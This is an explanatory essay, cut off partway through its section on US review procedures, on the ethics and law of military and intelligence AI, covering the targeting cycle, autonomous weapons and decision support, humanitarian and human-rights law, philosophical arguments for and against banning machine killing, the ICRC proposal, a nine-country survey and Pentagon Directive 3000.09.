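# Ethical limits on military and intelligence AI, and where human oversight matters

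## Military and intelligence AI, and the rules that already apply

Military and intelligence AI is software that armed forces and intelligence agencies use to collect and sort information, advise commanders, guide weapons and, in some cases, select what to attack. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) lists its uses as intelligence and surveillance, logistics and office work, command and decision support, cyber and electronic warfare, targeting, and autonomous lethal systems. The paper sorts these uses by whether the system takes a direct part in lethal force and by how much of the decision people hand over to it. They range from a program that predicts when a truck engine will fail, which is low on both measures, to a drone that selects and attacks people without an operator, which is high on both.

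Most of the ethical disputes are about which of these uses require a person to decide, and what that person must be able to do. The second question matters as much as the first, because an officer can approve a strike in a few seconds without understanding it.

### From data to a strike

For targets that come up too late for the normal planning cycle, the doctrine of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) sets out a six-step sequence called dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In plain terms, people find something, identify it, decide what to do, attack, and assess the result. The sequence is colloquially called the kill chain, according to The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial handbook page that restates US doctrine.

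Finding targets starts with data from sensors and intercepts, such as drone video, satellite images, phone calls and handset locations. Analysts cannot review all of it, so software filters the data and flags what looks relevant. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe software that can also nominate a person as a possible target because his daily habits correlate with those of people already under suspicion. An analyst can check such a flag against another source, and a commander can narrow what the software looks for, but what the software left out is much harder to check. A tool that ranks targets also influences what its users look at.

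Identification means establishing that the thing on the screen is what it appears to be. Italy's reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) places this in the "fix" step for short-notice targets. Software can match an image to a known type of vehicle, or compare readings from several aircraft and satellites. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. A Bloomberg report on the revision, which NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a larger role for AI in corroborating target data. Some targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which would alert a person if the map showed a clinic where the target file listed a barracks. At this step the person can reject the match or ask for another look.

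Then someone has to decide whether to attack, when, and with what. Software can compare courses of action, show which weapons are available and estimate damage to the surroundings. It can also recommend a munition, and Blanchard and Bruun cite a US start-up that advertised a chatbot for this purpose. A person has the most discretion at this stage, because the officer can refuse, wait, ask for a smaller bomb or send the file back.

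People have less opportunity to intervene once a weapon is launched. An operator may still be able to abort if the radio link holds and the flight lasts some minutes. If the weapon selects its own target, the decision to activate it may have been the last human decision before the strike. Afterwards, software can help estimate the damage and prepare reports on the attack, and an officer decides whether to strike again. If anyone kept the records, investigators can use them to work out who knew what.

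In practice the steps overlap and sometimes run in reverse, and Blanchard and Bruun stress that a decision to use force can originate long before the attack. The officer who gives final approval relies on information that other people and their software have already shaped. That officer may also have less time to decide because, according to the revised US doctrine, AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it, and speed up operations.

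### From data to an intelligence report

Intelligence work follows a similar sequence but ends in a report. Officials state what they want to know, an agency collects material, specialists make it usable, analysts judge what it means, and the agency sends the findings to whoever asked.

AI is used mostly in the middle of that sequence. During collection, it can filter traffic to select what to keep. In processing, it transcribes and translates calls, compares faces and links phone numbers to names. In analysis, it summarises documents, identifies patterns and makes forecasts, and a language model can draft the report. People can intervene at each of these stages. A judge or minister can refuse to authorise the collection. A linguist can replay the call, an analyst can test a claim against other sources and state how confident she is, and a senior reviewer can hold the report back. The official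 who receives the report can ask what it is based on.

Errors are hard for the final reader of an intelligence report to see. A mistranslated word can reach a minister as a finding, with no trace of the original recording. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that organisations verify the machine's outputs at set stages and assign someone to weigh those outputs and communicate them properly in the wider assessment. The report may lead to a person being put on a watch list, and in wartime it may be the first step towards a strike.

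### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals, and the system strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon therefore cannot know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

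A weapon can meet the definition of autonomous without using AI. A landmine does, and the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A drone that steers itself but attacks only what a pilot has chosen falls outside the definition. The ICRC reports that, apart from mines, armed forces today mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians and nearly always with an operator watching. It also sees these limits loosening.

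A decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets, assessments or courses of action to a person who decides. If it misidentifies a civilian as a fighter, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. How much protection the human decision gives depends on whether the person is in a position to doubt the output. Blanchard and Bruun warn that when an operator passively approves recommendations, the support tool effectively becomes an autonomous weapon.

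A single machine can also fall on either side of the boundary, depending on its mode. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires the missile, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target without the operator.

Soldiers and engineers often describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves each action. The Altius, a drone from the US arms company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that an operator must still make the final call on each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Armed forces have for years used close-in defence systems this way to shoot down incoming missiles. With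 a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U as autonomous. It is a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area and dives on what it finds, and it can reportedly select and attack targets even where jamming has cut off radio control. Outsiders can seldom confirm such accounts, and the Turkish outlet Anews noted in November 2026 that public information does not always establish how far people took part in a particular attack.

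American practice may be moving along this scale. The revised doctrine calls the current arrangement "human in the loop" and envisions future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Jungherr and colleagues, summarising earlier scholarship, write that a person in the loop needs to understand the system's behaviour, follow it as it happens and intervene if it goes wrong, and that others must be able to hold that person responsible for the result. Oversight can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. For example, an analyst may see a bus on the video but clear the strike because the software has labelled it a troop carrier. Another failure is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one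 can fairly be held to account because no one foresaw or controlled the machine's behaviour. It can arise when the cause lies somewhere among many designers, testers, commanders and operators, none of whom did anything plainly wrong.

### The law of armed conflict, in one example

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, limits whom and what armed forces may attack and how. The main rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, and customary law binds states that have not joined it. The duty to comply falls on the people who use an AI system, not on the system itself, as the ICRC wrote in a 2025 submission to the United Nations. The ICRC expects well-designed decision support to help reduce civilian harm in some cases, and it did not conclude that people should avoid such tools.

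Three of those rules come up often. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality in attack prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians. Suppose a mobile missile launcher has stopped beside a block of flats.

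The launcher is a military objective by its nature and its crew are combatants, so the attacker may target them. The attacker may not target the flats, which are civilian. If the vehicle were an ordinary lorry that the army had borrowed, whether the attacker could target it would depend on how the army was using it at the moment of the strike. If in doubt, the attacker would have to treat a normally civilian object as civilian.

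The attacker must then weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Suppose thirty people are asleep upstairs. Destroying the launcher brings a large and immediate advantage if it is about to fire on a city, but a much smaller one if it has fired its last missile and the crew are waiting for a tow. The attacker must also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as a hospital losing power because the blast cut a cable. The treaty contains no formula for comparing lives with launchers, so the commander has to judge beforehand, on the information reasonably available, whether the harm would be excessive.

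Even if the expected harm is not excessive, the attacker must still look for ways to reduce it. That means checking that the vehicle is a launcher, choosing a weapon and a moment that spare the residents, warning them unless circumstances do not permit it, and calling off the strike if a school bus pulls up. If the launcher is likely to drive into open country in twenty minutes and poses no threat before then, the rule may well require the attacker to wait.

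An officer using decision-support software still reasons about one launcher and one building, although the facts now come partly from a machine. An autonomous weapon changes that reasoning. Suppose the commander releases a drone at noon to hunt launchers of this type over twenty kilometres of farmland and suburb until two o'clock. She will not see the flats before the strike. The ICRC holds that she must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period, and allow for foreseeable changes. She can do that only if the types of target, the area, the duration and the presence of civilians are strictly limited. This is a demanding reading, and the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law. States have also not agreed on a treaty protocol specific to autonomous weapons.

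Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review, before any battle, whether they could lawfully use a new weapon. This rule plainly covers autonomous weapons, but it is less clear whether it covers decision-support software. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC argues that states should review such software if it forms part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons, but states have yet to address the question systematically.

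### Surveillance in peacetime

An agency that reads emails or tracks phones in peacetime must comply with human rights law. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows interference only if it is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for aims such as national security.

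Courts and UN bodies have drawn a test from these provisions, usually called necessity and proportionality. The agency must have a legal basis clear enough for people to know when it may watch them, and it must pursue a legitimate aim. The intrusion must be necessary for that aim, which rules it out if a milder measure would work, and it must be no greater than the aim justifies.

If an agency suspects an embassy driver of spying, tapping his phone for a month under a warrant may well pass the test. Running face recognition on every camera in the capital to learn whom he meets would expose millions of people whom nobody suspects, and the agency would have to explain why it could not simply follow him. AI makes the camera search more tempting because the agency no longer needs someone to watch every screen.

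"Proportionality" has two meanings that are easily confused. In war, an attacker may lawfully proceed even when it expects civilians to die, so long as the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the attacker has taken feasible precautions. In surveillance, a person has a right to privacy, and the state must justify intruding on it. The law of war and human-rights law can also apply together, since the International Court of Justice has held that human-rights law does not lapse when a war begins.

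### Legal duties, policy rules and ethical constraints

A legal duty binds a state whether or not its current government agrees with it. It comes from treaty, custom or domestic law, and a breach can lead to claims against the state or, for the most serious violations, to the prosecution of individuals. A government or an armed force sets a policy rule for itself and can tighten, waive or withdraw it. The US directive on autonomous weapons, with its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", is a policy rule. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, whereas no president could order a change to the Geneva Conventions.

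Law and policy are easy to confuse because soldiers receive both as orders. A no-strike list, for instance, names places that forces may not attack. According to one comment in the NATO document, a place may be listed for policy reasons, so attacking a listed place does not always violate the law.

An ethical constraint is a claim about what people ought not to do even where law and policy allow it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made such a claim when he called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". The ICRC also holds that states must address ethical concerns in addition to their legal duties. Many people seem to share the unease, although this doesn't show that the moral view is right. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, although respondents were fairly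 tolerant of other military uses.

In the case of the launcher, the commander might conclude that the law permits the strike despite the people upstairs, but her army's policy might still forbid it without a general's signature. If she got the signature and sent an autonomous weapon, a campaigner who finds the weapon repugnant might still object that no machine should have selected the target. This is a moral objection, so the strike's legality does not answer it, and it does not show that existing law forbids the weapon.

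## The case for forbidding machines to decide to kill

A campaigner who objects to a lawful strike on the launcher has to explain what is wrong with it, because a government cannot work out from repugnance alone which weapons to give up. Philosophers have offered three explanations, which concern blame for the deaths, the rights of the people killed, and the killer's reasons for acting. None depends on machines making more mistakes than soldiers, so better engineering alone would not answer them.

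### Who answers for the deaths

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI does it.

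Sparrow starts from the premise that an army fights justly only if someone can be held morally responsible for the people it kills. He thinks this is the least that respect for an enemy requires, and that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who decided and why. A practical reason is that courts cannot prosecute war crimes unless they can identify those responsible. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, and condemns only weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

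He then argues that no candidate for blame is suitable. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience will do things they could neither predict nor control, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer is a more plausible candidate, because an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But unlike a shell, the machine chooses its target, and the more it really chooses, the more the officer would be punished for decisions that were not hers. Sparrow holds that blaming the machine itself makes sense only if punishing it does, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. A machine that could truly suffer would have moral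 claims of its own, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to bear the blame. He concludes that using the weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the punishment.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. It concerns machines that have something like beliefs and values of their own and revise them as they go. He wrote that the "fire and forget" weapons of his day raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. On that reading, his argument doesn't cover a drone that homes in on a radar signal, or most of the autonomous weapons that armed forces use today. A weapon that kept learning after its release would come closer to the machines he describes.

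Sparrow thought that requiring a human operator's approval would solve the problem for a while, but he expected armies to abandon the requirement as combat sped up and enemies attacked the radio links. Once one country could do without approval, others would have a strong incentive to follow. He added that a fighter pilot who fires because an AI has marked an aircraft as hostile is already relying on a machine's decision, so decision-support systems raise a version of the same problem.

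Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers undermines his argument. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, had children abducted and armed. They see no doubt that he and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed, because it is negligent to give a lethal task to someone who is not competent to do it. They contrast this with the murder of the British toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-olds in 1993. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it. An army that deploys a machine is in Kony's position rather than the parents', because it armed the machine and knew roughly what might happen.

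This reply refutes the claim that nobody could be responsible. A commander can be at fault for releasing a weapon that was likely to kill someone wrongfully, even without foreseeing a particular wrongful killing. The reply also reduces the unfairness to the officer, since blame can go to the generals and ministers who approved the weapon.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever the machine does, which they call a "blank check". The relatives of someone it killed would then know who was responsible, but they would still have no reason for the death, and a general who accepted responsibility would gain no more control over the weapon.

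### When an error is nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller concede that some deaths would still be nobody's fault, and they use the example of a bridge to explain why. Engineers design a bridge to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that law or morality requires. It covers the loads, temperatures and earthquakes the bridge must withstand. If a driver takes a seven-ton truck across a bridge marked for five tons and it collapses, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame, and probably the inspector as well. But if the bridge falls in a flood expected only once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because the money needed to withstand such a flood was better spent elsewhere.

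They divide responsibility for weapons in the same way. Public authorities decide how reliably a weapon must spare civilians, engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it only in the conditions it was approved for. Suppose a robot attacks one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, which the standard permits. Each such death is tragic and goes against the victim's right not to be attacked, but everyone involved has done what morality required.

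That conclusion is acceptable only if the standard is fair to the civilians who bear the risk. They never agreed to it, and the soldiers whom the robots protect are on the other side. Simpson and Müller therefore consider how risk is distributed as well as how many people die. They use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts expected deaths to 11 by almost eliminating the risk for 19 million people, but it makes the risk five times higher for the remaining million. This is objectionable even though it saves lives, because the million are made worse off for the sake of the others. Simpson and Müller compare it with a policy that removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the other half, which benefits people unequally but makes everyone safer and leaves ten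 expected deaths.

They argue that autonomous weapons can resemble this last policy, with soldiers at home facing no risk and the enemy's civilians facing less than they would from a human army. They therefore set two conditions: the weapons must expose civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as is technically feasible. They do not claim to know whether machines will meet the first condition, and engineers still disagree about it.

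The argument is sound for a given military operation, but the number of operations may also change. Asaro (2012) points out in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that weapons which keep a country's own soldiers out of danger make going to war politically easier. If a government fights more often as a result, civilians could face more danger overall even though each strike is more accurate. The comparison with a bridge also has a weakness. Engineers can estimate how often a river will flood, but an enemy will adapt, using decoys and disguises to make a weapon fail, so an error rate measured in trials may not hold in combat.

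Sparrow's argument therefore holds only for a weapon whose error rate nobody has established and whose standard no official has set, because nobody would have properly taken responsibility for the deaths it caused. The argument does not rule out a well-tested weapon that armed forces use within known limits.

### The right to a human decision

Asaro is a philosopher of technology who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Sparrow and two others in 2009. His argument begins with the rights of the person killed. Everyone has a right to life, which others may override only under limited conditions, and a person has to determine whether those conditions hold. Asaro finds the same requirement for human judgment implicit in the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity. He argues that an automated process cannot give a human life the consideration it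 is due. He concludes that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case".

A criminal trial illustrates the idea. If a state used a formula to convict a defendant without anyone hearing his case, he would have a complaint even if he were guilty. His complaint would be about how the state reached the verdict, so a more accurate formula would not resolve it.

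Asaro applies the duty to police forces, border guards and prisons as well as armies. It also covers weapons whose parts are far apart, such as a computer that takes in video from a drone and directs a missile launched from elsewhere. He does not oppose military technology as such, and wants governments to invest in tools that help people make better decisions.

Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, counts Asaro among the writers who object to these weapons on grounds of human dignity, and notes that other philosophers have criticised the reliance on dignity. The dignity objection is that a person must not be killed by a process that cannot understand what killing is. A sensor detects heat and shape, but nothing in the system understands that a life is at stake. A soldier can understand this, even if he gives it little thought.

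One objection is that ordinary weapons do not respect dignity either. Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect*, arguing that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect, and that this sets them apart from accepted weapons. A 2016 reply with the same main title calls that distinction illusory. An artillery shell cannot understand anything about the people it kills, and the crew that fired it may never learn who they were.

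The objection is weaker against Asaro, because the duty he describes falls on people, not weapons. A gun crew that shells an enemy battery has determined that force against that target is legitimate, and the shell only carries out that decision. But nobody decides that the person who steps on an anti-personnel mine may be killed. Supporters of a prohibition can accept this, because mines are more a precedent for it than a counterexample. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that such mines are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies, and most states have banned them under the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, although the United States, Russia and China never joined.

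A harder example is artillery fire at a wood where enemy infantry are thought to be hiding. Nobody considers the soldiers one by one, yet few people think this violates their dignity. The scope of Asaro's duty depends largely on what counts as a "case". If it means each person killed, the duty would forbid a good deal of accepted warfare. If it means each attack, a commander may fulfil the duty by sending a drone into one field for ten minutes, after establishing that the only vehicles there are enemy tanks. She would not fulfil it by letting the drone search for targets across a suburb for a day, because no one would have judged each attack.

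This second reading fits existing military practice better, but it means the argument from dignity supports a narrower ban than Asaro wants. The ban would still cover weapons that select their victims over wide areas and long periods.

Simpson and Müller also reject the idea that saving more lives justifies wronging a few. They argue instead that each civilian could reasonably accept a lower chance of being killed. Someone who shares Asaro's view can answer that a wrongful death is just as wrongful when it was less likely. Testing a weapon could not settle the dispute, because both sides could accept the same casualty figures and still disagree.

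### Moral judgment and the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a different case in 2015. According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article that criticises both them and Sparrow, they argue that nobody can codify moral reasoning and that an autonomous weapon cannot act for the right reasons. Each claim supports a *pro tanto* objection, which counts against the weapon but which stronger considerations could outweigh.

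The claim about codification starts from the idea that no list of rules, however long, captures what a person with good judgment knows. Proportionality is an example, because the law has no formula for it. If a machine can only follow rules, it will sooner or later face a situation where following them is wrong, and it will have no way to detect the error.

Moral reasoning cannot be written as rules, but with machine learning, this no longer proves that a machine could never reach the right verdicts. Developers no longer have to write down every rule, because a system can learn unstated patterns from examples. Such a system may still lack moral judgment, since it may have learned something that only resembles judgment in the cases on which it was trained.

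The claim about reasons would hold even if the machine always made the right decision. A good soldier fires because the target threatens others and the attack is justified, whereas a machine that strikes the same target at the same moment does not act for reasons at all. On this view, the machine's act lacks something morally important, even though an observer could not see the difference.

Human soldiers may kill a legitimate target for bad reasons, such as hatred or enjoyment. We think badly of such soldiers, but we don't usually conclude that the attack itself was impermissible, and armies do not test each soldier's motives before letting him fire. If bad reasons do not make a lawful killing impermissible, the absence of reasons should not either. This reply defeats any attempt to base an absolute ban on motives, but a smaller point remains. A soldier with bad motives can still recognise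 that an order is wrong and refuse it, while a machine can refuse only in situations someone has prepared it for.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle, and that the objections from responsibility and from reasons both rest on an incoherent idea. If a weapon really makes decisions, it is hard to explain why it is not responsible for them. If it does not, the reasons that matter are those of the people who built and released it, and those reasons may be good.

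The second possibility describes current weapons better, and it answers much of the objection about reasons. When a ship's captain switches on a system that shoots down incoming missiles, she has a good reason that covers everything the system is likely to do. A person's reasons cover less of what a weapon does when it roams more widely. A commander who releases a drone to destroy launchers has a reason to destroy launchers in general, but she has no view about whether to attack the one beside the flats because she does not know it is there. The remaining concern is much the same as with dignity, namely how far a person's judgment extends to the particular attack.

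### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021, the ICRC has urged states to address this concern with new law that would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all others. States discuss the subject in Geneva.

It would first prohibit unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. An example would be a weapon that kept learning after its release and changed what it treated as a target, so that a commander could not judge its attacks in advance. The ban would also remove the weapons for which Sparrow's worry about blame is most serious.

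The other prohibition would cover autonomous weapons that target people, even combatants whom a soldier could lawfully shoot. The reasons are partly ethical, and close to Asaro's, and partly legal. A person's legal status can change in seconds. Soldiers gain protection from attack when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and civilians lose theirs while they take a direct part in the fighting. Sensors that match heat and shape to a stored profile are poorly suited to detecting such changes.

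For all other autonomous weapons the ICRC proposes four kinds of restriction:

- **Target.** The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature. A missile launcher qualifies. A borrowed lorry does not, because a sensor may be unable to detect how the army is using it.
- **Place.** Forces should use the weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A machine cannot weigh civilian lives against military advantage, and in an empty area it does not have to.
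- **Duration and area.** Limits on how long the weapon operates, how far it ranges and how many strikes it makes keep the commander's information up to date.
- **Supervision.** A person must be able to follow the weapon and switch it off in time if something happens that nobody expected.

A warship's defence against missiles would probably pass. Its targets are narrow, the sea around it is usually empty, and the crew can shut it down. The drone that searches farmland and suburbs for two hours would fail because of where it flies and for how long. The restrictions also support one another. If jamming cuts the radio link, nobody can supervise the weapon, and the limits on place and duration have to protect civilians without that supervision.

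The ICRC's line between people and objects is harder to defend on moral grounds, because it depends on what the target profile describes and not on who dies. A drone programmed to strike launchers kills their crews as surely as one programmed to strike people. If every person has a right to a human decision before being killed, the crews have it too. The distinction makes more sense as a precaution against error, since a launcher remains a military objective whoever is inside it, and its crew's surrender is less likely to go unnoticed than that of a soldier on foot. Anyone who fully accepts Asaro's argument would find the ICRC's proposal too permissive.

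### The appeal to public conscience

Supporters of a ban also appeal to public opinion. Under Additional Protocol I, custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people where no treaty rule applies. The survey by Jungherr and colleagues is one way to test whether public conscience condemns these weapons.

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. It recruited them from online panels, using quotas for age, gender and region to resemble each country's internet users. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three uses were non-lethal and three were lethal, and the human role became progressively smaller within each group. The most extreme use was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without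 human intervention. Respondents also rated their agreement with moral statements from 1 to 7, including one that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control.

The averages show broad agreement with the principle, together with some willingness to accept the weapon:

| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control (agreement) | AI identifies targets for future air strikes (appropriateness) | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention (appropriateness) |
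|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.92 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 5.04 | 4.65 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 4.67 | 3.89 |
| France | 6.12 | 5.03 | 4.42 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.93 | 4.22 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.22 | 4.87 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.38 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.49 | 5.41 | 4.98 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place. Average agreement with the moral principle was well above 4 in every country. The autonomous defence system was the least popular use, but its average rating fell below 4 only in the United Kingdom. Spanish respondents gave the system 4.87 for appropriateness, yet their average agreement that using lethal autonomous weapons is "morally unacceptable" was 5.71.

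The wording may explain part of this. People easily agree with a general statement about life and death, and the scenario describes defence, which they tend to judge more leniently than attack. Some respondents may also hold the principle sincerely but make an exception when their own country is under threat. The survey cannot show which explanation is right.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no connection with overall support for the six uses. In an unplanned analysis, it did predict lower support for the autonomous defence system, with a standardised coefficient of −0.17. The belief that AI benefits society predicted higher support much more strongly, with a coefficient of 0.74. Most people who object to machines killing on their own therefore do not seem to object to military AI in general.

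The averages may overstate support, because people with stronger principled objections were more likely to give no rating at all. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have had more direct experience of war. Small differences between countries mean little, because people in different countries may use the scale differently.

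The results support the claim that people in very different countries want human control over decisions to kill, but not the stronger claim that the public condemns every weapon that attacks without human approval. Respondents also did not rate a drone that hunts individual people, which the ICRC would prohibit outright. Jungherr and colleagues expect principled opposition to matter more if the question described an attacking weapon instead of a defensive one.

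## The case for leaving the level of control to commanders

Governments that oppose a ban usually accept that a person must be responsible for every use of force, but they reject a rule that fixes in advance what that person has to do. They argue that the law already binds the people who plan and order attacks, that commanders answer for every weapon they use, and that the right degree of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation. The United States has turned this view into a written policy with a review procedure.

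### Why not require approval for every attack?

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions set out what an attacker must achieve and avoid, but not when a person has to decide. A commander who releases a weapon whose effects she cannot predict has probably failed in her duty to take precautions, whether or not somebody approves the shot. Defenders of the current law conclude that it can already prohibit reckless uses of autonomy without a separate rule.

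A rule that kept a human in the loop for every attack would also ban weapons that armed forces have used for decades, such as automatic ship defences and the radar-hunting Harpy. If a warship's radar detects a missile twelve kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the crew has 40 seconds before it hits. An officer could approve one shot in that time. But if eight missiles arrive together, she has five seconds for each, and the ship's guns need some of that time to work, so some of the missiles would get through.

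Whether a person approved each strike is also a poor measure of how much judgment went into it. An officer who clears forty strikes in a shift, with a few seconds for each, is in the loop for every one. A commander who spends a day studying an empty stretch of sea, then releases a weapon that attacks only warships within an area she has marked out, has probably thought harder about what she is doing, even though she doesn't approve the individual attacks.

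Armies also have practical reasons to want this flexibility. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the radio link as the weak point of today's drones. If jamming or terrain cuts the link, most drones crash or drift off course. A typical strike with one small attack drone in Ukraine also takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. A military cannot staff very large numbers of drones this way.

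These arguments defeat a rule that a person must approve every attack, and they are a serious problem for Asaro if his "each and every case" means each target. But they do not defeat the ICRC's proposal, which would leave a ship's missile defence in service. The remaining dispute is whether limits on targets, places and duration should be the same for every state or whether each state's officials should set them for each weapon.

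### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The trade publication Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and an advisory working group, but no major new limits. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, went through the new text in detail in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

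The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive calls a weapon with that safeguard "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected.

A specific target group means a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, not a model of tank. An officer who fires a homing missile at a flotilla she has identified is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the missile selects which ship to hit. A drone that searches farmland and suburbs for any launcher of one type is autonomous.

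Some cases are harder to classify. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition rules out treating every tank in the area as part of the group, but it does not settle whether the drones may individually hunt down the tanks that did belong to it.

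The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems (DefenseScoop, 2023). The exclusion of non-weapons may matter more now, because targeting software on a command post's computers may not count as a weapon system. The CSIS analysts want the Pentagon to extend the definition to any software that can select and engage targets by directing weapons.

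The directive's central standard requires designers to build every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate" and never uses the phrase "human in the loop". The judgment may concern a single target or the decision to release a weapon in a given place for a given time.

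More concrete requirements support the standard. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or obtain further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. Testers must try it under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, because an error rate measured on a quiet test range is a poor guide to how the weapon will perform against decoys.

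Under the Pentagon's directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. Simpson and Müller set a stricter condition, requiring the risk to civilians to be as low as is technically feasible.

### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff verify that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgment, that the weapon will stay within its intended time and area, and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a preliminary legal review and plans for testing.

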